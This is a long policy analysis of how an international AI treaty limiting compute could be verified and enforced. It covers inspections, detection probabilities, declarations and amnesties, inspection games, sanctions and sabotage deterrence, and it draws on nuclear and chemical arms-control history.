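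Nuclear warheads are harder to check because their shape and materials are secret. Inspectors can use an information barrier, a closed device that measures the warhead's radiation, compares the result with agreed values and shows only a green or a red light. The inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged the light, and the host has to trust that the device doesn't keep the measurements. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls for "demonstrable control" over such information, meaning that the host can see that a tool collects only what the two sides agreed. To provide this, the inspecting state may have to explain how its sensors work.

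Another approach adapts zero-knowledge proofs, like those proposed for AI models, to physical objects. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 700 neutrons through to one detector and 400 to another. The host secretly sets the first detector to start at 300 and the second at 600, so that both finish at about 1,000. The inspectors see the same number on both and learn nothing about the design, but a fake warhead would probably produce different numbers. The host might adjust the detectors to suit a fake, so it prepares two sets, and the inspectors decide at random which to use on the suspect warhead and which on a reference warhead they already accept as genuine.

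Both methods are still at the stage of prototypes and experiments, and neither has been used to check warheads under a treaty. Inspectors under New START, an American-Russian treaty, have used neutron detectors for a simpler task, confirming that objects the host declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. It is easier to show that something is absent than to describe it without revealing its design. Similarly, it should be easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off, as a state claims, than to describe what it is doing without revealing secrets.

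### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley, an AI researcher at Canada's Western University, proposed in August 2026 that treaty monitoring have a property he calls filterability. Inspectors would receive the answer to an agreed question, separated from everything else on the computers, and the host could check what they had collected, kept and passed on.

| Claim | What inspectors would learn | What the host would hide | Possible tool |
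|---|---|---|---|
| This site has 10,000 chips | Number, type and power supply | Users and purpose | Managed access |
| No training run passed the limit | Yes or no | Code, data and weights | Reruns on trusted computers |
| This model lacks a banned ability | Pass or fail | The model | Tests in a neutral data centre |
| These chips are off | Almost no power use | Nearly everything else | Meters and seals |

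The inspecting side also has secrets to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a host that saw the questions could train its model to pass. He thinks the confidential computing already built into some chips is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China, because its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by either country.

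Even a trustworthy computer can reveal too much through its answers. Suppose a site has between 1 and 1,024 chips in use, and inspectors may ask whether the number is above any figure they choose. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal the exact number. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask and how often.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes letting users of commercial services inspect each disclosure. A treaty could likewise let the host read every result before it left the building, as long as blocking a result counted as a refusal. But automatic checks will not cover everything. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites proven limits on how quickly anyone can verify certain computations, even when nothing has to be kept private.

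Daley also warns that better analysis can extract more secrets from the same data. From a year of simple compliance reports, analysts might learn when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its chips fail, especially if they combine the reports with satellite images and job advertisements. A state would also have to consider what future AI systems might infer from reports it hands over today. It may therefore share less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand greater access.

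The warning seems right for data that a state provides under the treaty, though nobody has yet measured the danger for a real monitoring system. Rules on deleting the data would offer limited protection, because a rival can't prove that it has kept no copy of a report, just as a state can't prove that it has kept no copy of a model. It would be safer to let only the final yes-or-no answer leave the site. Better analysis of satellite pictures is less of a reason to reject a treaty, because rivals will take those pictures anyway. Coe and Vaynman find that improved satellites helped the superpowers reach their first agreement on strategic arms.

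Daley acknowledges that filterability against a determined state is still conjecture. He cites an early demonstration that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks. He wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test candidate systems together before states become committed to their treaty positions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also calls for more testing.

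Filterability can protect what happens inside a known site, but a government may want to hide a secret site's existence or location. Inspectors cannot check that a list of sites is complete without learning where at least some of them are.

### Obstacles inside the state

In most countries, an official who described a classified programme to foreign inspectors would be committing a crime, so a treaty would need matching national laws. Australia has such a law for chemical weapons (Australian Government, 1994). It provides for challenge inspections and managed access, and makes it an offence to make false statements or interfere with monitoring equipment. An AI law could also release staff from their secrecy oaths when they report to the office preparing the declaration.

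That office might not know what to ask about, and officials could sign a false declaration in good faith because nobody had told them about a project. In the United States, the defence secretary can restrict reports on the most sensitive military programmes to eight members of Congress. During the arms talks of about 1970, a Soviet general reportedly asked American delegates not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his own civilian colleagues. To reduce the risk of a false declaration, the head of government could order every agency and contractor to report to a small team cleared to see everything.

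Contractors also have trade secrets to protect. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The resulting system lets states and the OPCW agree in advance how a particular plant will be inspected, and AI companies could ask for the same. West Germany worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. It still accepted inspections, partly because they would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

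The armed forces may demand that their computers be exempt from monitoring. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants. According to Coe and Vaynman, it provided for none at military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They defend this omission, arguing that fuller access might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran and that imperfect monitoring can still be enough.

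For AI, this depends on the size of the exemption and the limit on training. If the 30,000 secret chips in the example were exempt, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day, but would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^27. The exemption would therefore defeat the MIRI draft's limit, but a treaty with the higher limit might still work. Instead of a complete exemption, negotiators could let the armed forces hide what their chips are doing but not how many they have, and restrict the speed of the links between small groups of chips.

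A state that refused to admit inspectors could still make remote monitoring easier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes this for nuclear weapons, because Russia opposes intrusive visits. Satellite images could show new construction at a military data centre and perhaps confirm that the centre was off, but they could not show what it was computing.

### Accusers with secrets of their own

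A government that discovers a covert programme may be unable to explain how it knows. If it publishes an intercepted message, the other state will change its codes, and if it describes a meeting, it may expose the person who reported it. Coe and Vaynman credit the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson with identifying this kind of dilemma, in which revealing one violation can make the next harder to detect. But if the accuser withholds its evidence, an honest state that has been wrongly accused cannot rebut it.

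A state that suspects another of cheating could give an international inspectorate only an address and the type of violation, and leave the inspectors to gather the evidence, as the IAEA does after a tip. This protects the accuser's source only if many people could have known the address. Both states would also have to trust the inspectorate. The accuser might fear that it would overlook cheating, and the accused might fear that a rival's spies would infiltrate it, as US spies reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

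### Disclosing in stages

A state could disclose its programme in stages. It could first give its total number of chips and open its commercial data centres, then admit inspectors to classified sites, and later explain its past projects and models. This would give both sides time to test the protections on less sensitive sites. A cheating state could use the same time to hide things, so orders to preserve records and keep chips where they are would have to take effect when the state joins.

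A sealed declaration would make this safer. Suppose a state has 40 sites, some of them secret. It writes a full entry for each and immediately gives the other parties a hash of each entry, as a company would for its training snapshots. It adds random characters to each entry before hashing it so that nobody can guess the contents. If four of the 40 entries are false and the state opens ten for inspection, chosen at random by the other parties, they have a 70% chance of finding at least one false entry. Researchers have proposed a similar scheme for nuclear warheads.

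Sealing the list would also help an accuser, which could name the address of a suspected site without revealing its source. The state would then have to open the matching entry. If there were none, the declaration would be incomplete. But an accuser could use these requests to test its guesses about secret bases, so the treaty would have to limit the number of requests. A state could also keep a site off the list indefinitely if nobody suspected it.

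An amnesty could encourage states to correct their declarations. For example, during the first year, states could declare chips they had forgotten or hidden without being punished, and companies could do the same with smuggled chips they had bought. Without an amnesty, officials who had already signed a false declaration would have good reason to keep lying. From 2009 to 2018, the United States offered reduced penalties to taxpayers who disclosed secret foreign bank accounts. More than 50,000 people came forward, many because they feared their banks would soon name them. An AI amnesty would probably also work best if chip sellers were about to open their records.

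A state could abuse an amnesty by continuing its covert programme and confessing only when inspectors were close to discovering it, much as Syria amended its chemical declaration after inspectors confronted it with evidence. The amnesty should therefore cover only work done before the treaty took effect, and exclude anything inspectors had already asked about. The state would also have to put the chips, records and models from that work under monitoring. Otherwise it could admit to a secret training run, escape punishment and keep using the model.

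## How sure could the other parties be, and how sure would they need to be?

Even if a state declared its classified work, opened its sites and passed every inspection, its rivals could not be certain that it had no secret programme. They could only estimate how likely one was, then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Probability theory helps with the estimate, although most of the inputs are guesses.

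### What a clean year is worth

Suppose the other parties start with a 20% suspicion that a state has a covert programme. If it does, their inspectors and intelligence services have a 60% chance of discovering it each year. A year passes and they find nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives their new level of suspicion:

*Suspicion after a clean year = (prior suspicion × chance of missing a programme) ÷ (prior suspicion × chance of missing a programme + chance that the state is honest)*

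After one clean year, the probability that a state is cheating is (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9%. Of 100 such states, 20 would be cheating and inspectors would catch 12 of them, leaving eight cheats among the 88 states with clean records. A second clean year reduces the probability to about 4%.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance of detecting a covert AI programme, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks its 28 mechanisms by informal judgement. The table shows how much the answer depends on the chance of detection.

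| Yearly chance of detection | Suspicion after one clean year | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 15% | 11% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% | 17% | 13% |
| 60% in the first year, but a quarter of programmes are undetectable | 9% | 7% | 6% |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions 90% confidence as a level that verifiers might accept. One year without a detection is enough to reach that level if the yearly chance of detection is 60%, but it takes eight years if the chance is 10%.

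The last row assumes that a quarter of programmes are in a blind spot that no current method can reach. Inspectors catch 80% of the other programmes each year, so their overall chance in the first year is still 60%. But repeating the same search will never find the programmes in the blind spot, so suspicion never falls below about 6%, however many clean years follow. Inspectors would need a new method to reduce it further.

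Governments may also disagree because they started with different suspicions. After a year in which nothing was found, a government that initially put the chance of a secret programme at 50% would still put it at 29%, while one that started at 5% would put it at 2%. This may help explain why governments drew opposite conclusions from the same inspections in Iraq in 2003.

An honest state can also start cheating later. If the chance of this is 2% a year, suspicion settles at about 1.4% even with a 60% chance of detection and no blind spot.

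### Combining three checks

A 60% chance of detection could come from several weaker checks. Suppose that chip records have a 30% chance of exposing a programme, satellites and power data also have 30%, and witnesses have 20%. If the checks succeed or fail independently, their combined chance is:

*1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 61%*

If half of covert programmes are careless and the other half are so careful that none of the checks works, the checks must catch careless programmes 60%, 60% and 40% of the time to have the same average success as before. Together they catch 90% of the careless programmes, so the overall chance of detection falls to 45%. If all three checks tended to expose the same programmes, the overall chance could be as low as 30%, no better than the best check alone.

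Such shared failures are likely. A security service that can falsify sales records can probably also disguise a building and choose loyal staff. Inspectors might also use the same AI software to analyse all their evidence, so one flaw in it could weaken every check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its six layers "largely independent", but nobody has tested this against a state trying to defeat all of them.

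The weakest check limits a treaty's chance of detecting cheating. If inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing secret training at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, a rational state that wants to cheat will build a hidden one, so the treaty's real chance of detection is about 20%.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, missile treaties and test bans. These systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile. However, even if a system has caught three cheats out of three, its true chance of detecting each one could plausibly be as low as 37%, since at that rate it would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The record also leaves out any violations that stayed secret.

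### False alarms

Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest states. Suppose analysts have a list of 1,000 candidate buildings, one of which is a covert data centre. Their test has a 90% chance of flagging the covert site, but it also flags 5% of ordinary buildings. The test will produce about 50 false alarms, so any flagged building has less than a 2% chance of being the covert site.

If inspectors used the MIRI draft's 20 yearly challenge inspections on flagged buildings chosen at random, they would have about a 35% chance of reaching the covert site in the first year. If a building also had to be flagged by a second, independent test of the same quality, the false alarms would fall to two or three, and inspectors could visit every building still flagged. But the chance of missing the covert site would rise from 10% to 19%.

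A thousand candidates is roughly the number of data centres worldwide above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 for sites above 0.1 MW, which would mean between 500 and 1,500 false alarms. A covert site disguised as something other than a data centre would not be among the candidates.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. Verifiers could ask for an explanation, then investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks there, and finally ask the state to pause some of its computers. This places little burden on an honest state if a simple explanation settles the matter. But every step takes time, which a cheating state can use to finish its work or move the chips.

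### When does cheating pay?

A treaty can succeed without certain detection if the risk of being caught deters states from cheating. Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes early work by Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn, in which one player wants to break an arms treaty secretly and the other plans inspections.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Dresher's game, in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other player can count them. The MIRI draft's yearly limit of 20 visits creates a similar problem. If inspectors have used them all by October, the state knows that nobody can demand another until January. Inspectors should therefore keep some visits in reserve and make the dates hard to predict.

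The simplest version of the game has one decision. A state that cheats undetected gains *G*, and a state that inspectors catch pays a penalty *P*. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating brings an average return of (1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *P*. Complying is the better choice when:

*d > G ÷ (G + P)*

If the penalty for a violation is three times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the penalty and the gain are equal, the chance must be 50%, and if the gain is nine times the penalty, 90%. The other parties must also be willing to impose the penalty. If they acted on only half of the violations they found, the required chance in the first case would double to 50%.

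Deterrence is much harder if leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence would permanently dominate all others, because sanctions may then seem minor by comparison. If the gain is 99 times the penalty, deterrence requires a 99% chance of detection.

Gan applies this reasoning, with illustrative values, to two countries that have agreed to pause. Each values the pause at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If a country is caught cheating, the open race resumes, so cheating offers a gain of 0.7 and risks a loss of 1.5. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is therefore 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

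The threshold depends heavily on what leaders believe. If control of AI were worth five times as much, Gan's formulas would give a threshold of 62%. The threshold would stay below 70% however valuable control became, because Gan assumes that an open race could cause a catastrophe that would destroy that value. Leaders who saw no such danger would have less reason to fear a race, and the threshold for them would be 94% with the same fivefold increase. Deterrence is therefore weakest against governments that badly want superintelligence and do not think it is dangerous.

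Even if a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout, a state that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That risk might be acceptable if every government calculated its interests in this way, but a reckless or badly informed leader could still try.

### Detection has to come in time

A 60% yearly chance of detection gives much less assurance if the programme needs only a few months. If discovery is equally likely at any time, the chance is about 20% over three months and 7% over one month. As few as 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, and the chance of discovery in that time would be under 1%. Inspectors would therefore have to find the chips before the state used them, although exceeding the limit would not in itself produce a dangerous model.

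Governments also need time to check the evidence and act. Suppose a covert programme needs 12 months to succeed, and the other parties need three months to confirm a finding and four to stop the work. They must then discover the programme within its first five months. If they have a 60% chance of discovering it within 12 months, and the chance of discovery is the same each month, their chance of discovering it in time is 32%.

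Gan calls the time available the response window, and calculates the chance of discovery within it as:

*Chance of timely discovery = 1 − e^(−m × w)*

Here *w* is the window in months and *m* is the intensity of monitoring, or the average number of findings a month it would produce if a programme existed. The follower in Gan's model starts with a window of 12 months, so an intensity of 0.032 gives the required 32% chance of a finding within the window, although the average wait for one would be 31 months. Two years later the window is under six months, so deterrence requires an intensity of 0.067.

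In Gan's example, neither country would pay for a monitoring intensity above about 0.056, because monitoring would then cost more than the pause was worth to it. A voluntary pause can therefore last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out a voluntary pause from the beginning. To limit the chance of a successful breakout to 5%, the countries would need an initial intensity of 0.25, about four and a half times the most they would pay for.

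The dates depend on Gan's inputs and on the assumption that overtaking the paused rival is decisive. In the same model, the paused leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first once it restarts. More generally, a fixed deadline for detection can become too slow. If inspectors have promised to find any breakout within a year, finding one after ten months meets that standard. But a follower that breaks out 12 months into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

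Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a related concern about the AI Futures Project's plan, which would let permitted chips accumulate under monitoring. A party that broke the deal could use this large stock to advance very quickly. Forethought lists quick and reliable detection as the first challenge for the threat meant to prevent this.

### Three inspections or seven?

Governments have to decide how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were necessary because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for spying. Daley, in War on the Rocks, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate.

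Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year, one of which was a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the test site, and seven would have a 14% chance. Analysts could improve both figures by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but there was no scientific reason to think seven inspections would be enough and three would be useless. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and never resolved their differences. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, for which inspections were needed.

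By the 1980s, American officials were asking for "effective" verification. During the debate on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, explained that this meant being able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. This standard allowed for small undetected violations, but officials still had to judge what was significant and how much warning they needed.

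That judgement was easier for missiles, because a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance when each superpower had thousands of nuclear warheads. A single hidden training run might make no difference or might give one country a lasting advantage, and nobody can reliably predict which runs would matter. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A race that could end in a lasting monopoly may not give countries a similar reason for restraint.

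He therefore considers a less demanding treaty, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could continue developing AI. This treaty could tolerate a lower chance of detection than a ban, because if inspectors missed a run, the other side would lose some warning, whereas under a ban it might lose the main protection it joined for. But a country that expected to win a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

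Domestic politics can raise the standard further. Opponents of a treaty can always point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive inspections, which the other side may refuse because they would reveal too much.

### Optimists and sceptics

The MIRI team that wrote the draft treaty thinks a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle to verification than technical impossibility. It expects that if leaders believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would accept intrusive inspections, spend billions of dollars improving them and threaten force against a state that refused. In the inspection game, such leaders would see little gain in cheating and face a huge penalty if caught, so even a modest chance of detection might deter them.

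This argument is weakened because the most dangerous party would be one that did not share the fear of extinction. A government might join under pressure while privately expecting to control superintelligence. The fear also raises the standard of proof, because even a 4% suspicion is alarming if one undetected project could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that satellites and other national technical means would not detect every dangerous violation, so their draft also relies on people to report what they know.

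Supporters of Plan A have similar grounds for optimism. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. They also say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. But the remaining 1% of today's stock would still be about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

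One of the plan's co-authors gives a more cautious estimate in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. The project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, although it is possible that neither superpower will try. Even so, the co-author sees about a 20% risk over the first ten years, or a little over 2% a year, that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other parties to abandon their plans. The co-author is more worried that the deal will collapse or seriously weaken for other reasons, and cites a colleague's estimate of about 50% over the same period. These are personal judgements, but they come from people who recommend the plan.

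Daley is more doubtful that better technology will solve the problem, since it can also expose more secrets and lead states to share less. His argument does not show that verification must fail, and he says he assumes, but does not prove, that an acceptable bargain exists.

Much of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Someone who expects an uncontrolled race to end in disaster might find a 20% risk over ten years attractive, while someone who doesn't might find it reckless.

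### How long could a standard last?

Any fixed standard will weaken as developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Scher and colleagues use a 2025 estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments from the same year suggest a slower pace for small models, with efficiency improving less than a hundredfold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. The older estimate they examined, a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, comes to about 2.5-fold a year.

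Suppose dangerous training now takes a 100 MW site. The table shows how soon the same training would fit into a 10 MW site. Below that size, satellites become unreliable at detecting even sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 100 MW job fits into 10 MW |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |

These times assume the covert programme has only old chips. If it could also get new ones, and computing per watt kept improving 1.6-fold a year, the threefold case would take only about 18 months.

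Inspectors' workload would grow too. Epoch AI's *Model counts* identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It projects, by extrapolating from the trend, around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A treaty would change these numbers, but they show how quickly a limit that affected one developer could come to affect many.

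The standard would also become harder to meet as the world's stock of chips grows. To rule out 80,000 hidden H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to track 99.6% of the world's total today and 99.96% in 2029, when Plan A assumes a total of 200 million.

The parties could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to search for ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden capacity to fail before efforts to track new chips or monitor declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says verification is unlikely to prevent a given amount of training, or a given ability, indefinitely. It suggests using the time gained to understand the newest models and build defences before similar ones spread. Limits on chip production and on costly research experiments could provide more time, but with serious drawbacks.

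The MIRI draft's ban on research is meant to stop compute needs from falling. Koopmanschap and Barten did not investigate how much such bans could slow the decline and left that question to future work.

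## What happens if a state refuses or is caught, and would states agree at all?

Detecting a violation in time helps only if someone then acts. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, made this point in his 1961 article *After Detection—What?* He argued that a government thinking of breaking an agreement worries less about being discovered than about what the other side will do next. It may expect a weak response, because to respond, the injured government would have to spend money, risk a conflict and admit that its policy had failed.

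Germany's rearmament in the 1930s fits this description. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription, although the Treaty of Versailles forbade both. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet up to 35% of the size of Britain's.

In 1983, US satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States refused to conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. The pressure worked because the Soviet Union wanted the new agreement and the unfinished radar did little harm in the meantime. A covert AI programme might need only months to succeed, so six years of pressure could come too late.

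### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Nuclear treaties have a formal route from a finding of non-compliance to a punishment. IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The 35-member Board usually decides by simple majority, so no single country can veto a finding. The Board can call on the state to correct the violation, stop the agency's technical help and recommend that the General Conference, where all members vote, suspend the state's rights. It also reports the case to the Security Council, which can require all countries to impose sanctions and authorise force.

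A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto it. After the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993, the Council urged the country to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It imposed sanctions only in 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles and a bomb. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions that the other 13 members supported. In 2011 both had also voted against the IAEA board's decision to report Syria over its bombed reactor, and the Council never acted on that report.

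The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a procedure, known as snapback, for getting round the veto in the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which weakened the sanctions because they depend on countries applying them.

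An AI treaty would face this problem from the start, since the United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council. The MIRI draft's Executive Council would not solve it while those two are its only members. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to stop a challenge inspection, but that rule would leave nobody to vote on a council of two.

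Snapback might work better for a council of two. For example, permission to buy chips could expire every six months unless both governments renewed it. Either government could then punish the other without its consent, but it could also threaten to do so over an unrelated trade dispute.

A state that refuses an inspection may be honest and protecting real secrets, so the first response should be bearable for an honest state. The treaty could require it to switch off the chips at the site until the two sides settle the dispute. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, 100,000 idle H100s would cost about $4.8 million a day. A government could afford that for weeks to protect a military secret, but a cheating state would have to interrupt its banned training run. The rule works only at known sites where inspectors can measure the power supply.

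### Sanctions, chips and bombs

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would begin with ordinary pressure, such as economic sanctions, visa bans and limits on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. If these failed, the parties could disrupt the violator's AI work themselves and, as a last resort, destroy its AI infrastructure. Koopmanschap and Barten focus more on the supply of new chips, which the parties would refuse to anyone outside the tracking system. Aguirre would build part of the enforcement into chips that need regular permission to keep working at scale. If anyone could make these chips tamper-proof, they could stop a violator without a vote or military action.

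Cutting off a state's chip supply works slowly. Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents and has been increasing that stock by 40% a year. Six months after a complete cut-off, it would have about 15% fewer than it had planned, and all the chips it already owned would still work. This could slow a programme that needs years of growth, but not one that can finish with the chips it has.

The threat to withhold chips is also weaker against a country that has already lost much of its supply. On 16 November 2026 the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent abroad. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip that China could buy with a licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.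 Washington could instead offer to ease the restrictions and sell China better chips under monitoring, which would give China a reason to join.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of enforcement that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build AI capable of dominating it, and that expecting sabotage should deter each side from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

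The sabotage could begin quietly, with spies or hackers spoiling a training run. If the project continued, the rival could openly attack the data centre's power supply and eventually bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this balance already exists, because large data centres are easy to attack. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance what they would respond to and how, build large data centres far from cities, and accept some inspections.

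The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because under MAIM a government would attack first, on evidence about what its rival might be about to build, whereas nuclear retaliation would follow an unmistakable attack. If American missiles hit a data centre in China, or Chinese missiles hit one in Texas, the victim would have to decide within hours whether a larger war had begun. Hacking is less likely to cause a war, but it may not achieve much. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

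The evidence could also be wrong. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, because officials believed that a soil sample contained an ingredient for nerve gas. Nobody has since shown that the factory made chemical weapons. Suppose a government compares the cost of an attack, *C*, with the harm it expects from a rival's success, *H*. If the attack would certainly work, it pays whenever the chance *p* that the rival really is building dangerous AI satisfies:

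*p > C ÷ H*

If a government expects a rival's superintelligence to do five times as much harm as an attack to stop it, the government will attack whenever it puts the chance that the rival is building one above 20%. Nearly four in five of the attacks it made at just over 20% suspicion would hit a rival that wasn't building superintelligence. The more leaders fear superintelligence, the less evidence they would need to attack. Verification would make sabotage less dangerous as well as less necessary, because it could clear an innocent state before anyone attacked.

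An attacker also cannot count on success. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret enrichment programme. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities have not succeeded so far, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). A missile strike on a known data centre would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The threat of force also seems credible mainly against states that cannot hit back, so the MIRI draft's last resort would probably restrain middle-sized countries more than either superpower.

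### Why a state might disclose a secret programme

Argentina and Brazil show that rivals can disclose secret programmes without a war or a change of sides. Both had enriched uranium in secret, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Argentina's president told his Brazilian counterpart about the Argentine plant shortly before announcing it in 1983, and Brazil gave Argentina the same advance notice in 1987. The two presidents then visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which inspectors from each country check the other's sites.

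Argentina and Brazil mainly gained relief from a nuclear race that neither could easily afford. The same motive could work for AI if each government would rather have both stop than win. Disclosure then gives each the reassurance it needs. But if a government would still prefer to build superintelligence alone, it only learns from its rival's disclosure how far ahead or behind it is. Argentina and Brazil were fortunate in that respect, because neither had a bomb and elected civilians had recently replaced the generals in both countries.

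Other states have wanted something in return. Ukraine gave up about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads between 1994 and 1996, and received fuel for its nuclear power stations as the warheads left. Delivering the benefits in stages gave each side a reason to continue. Libya, by contrast, quickly lost interest in helping inspectors after other governments lifted sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A state could easily stop cooperating after a single delivery of chips, but this would be harder if it relied on a yearly allowance of computing time.

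Leaders and officials would also want protection for themselves. An amnesty for work done before the treaty could cover the state but still leave the people who ran the programme open to prosecution, since they may have smuggled chips or lied to their own parliament. Those same people would have to write the declaration, and they would leave out incriminating details if these could send them to prison.

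### What others concluded from Libya

Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in 2003. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. In March of that year, North Korea's foreign ministry had already called the 2003 bargain a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. When an American official proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, the North Koreans threatened to cancel a summit.

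The lesson from Libya is less clear than North Korea suggested. Libya had crates of centrifuge parts but no prospect of a bomb soon, and a bomb would have been of little use against rebels in its own cities. But a government deciding whether to disclose a secret programme will care more about Gaddafi's fate than about his programme's limited progress.

In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Ukraine had given up less of a deterrent than it may seem, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. A Chinese leader could reasonably doubt that any American promise would outlast the next election, and an American president could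 cite Russia's conduct as a reason to doubt any rival's guarantee.

A state that gave up its most advanced AI models in return for a guarantee would have to trust that no other state had kept better ones, because the others couldn't prove they hadn't. Giving up warheads requires less trust, because a state can see its rivals' remaining arsenals and judge the risk. Guarantees are therefore likely to persuade weaker states more easily than the two that lead in AI.

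### States outside the treaty

The states most likely to stay out of a treaty are often the ones whose participation matters most. Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but three of the four UN members that never did (India, Israel and Pakistan) built nuclear weapons.

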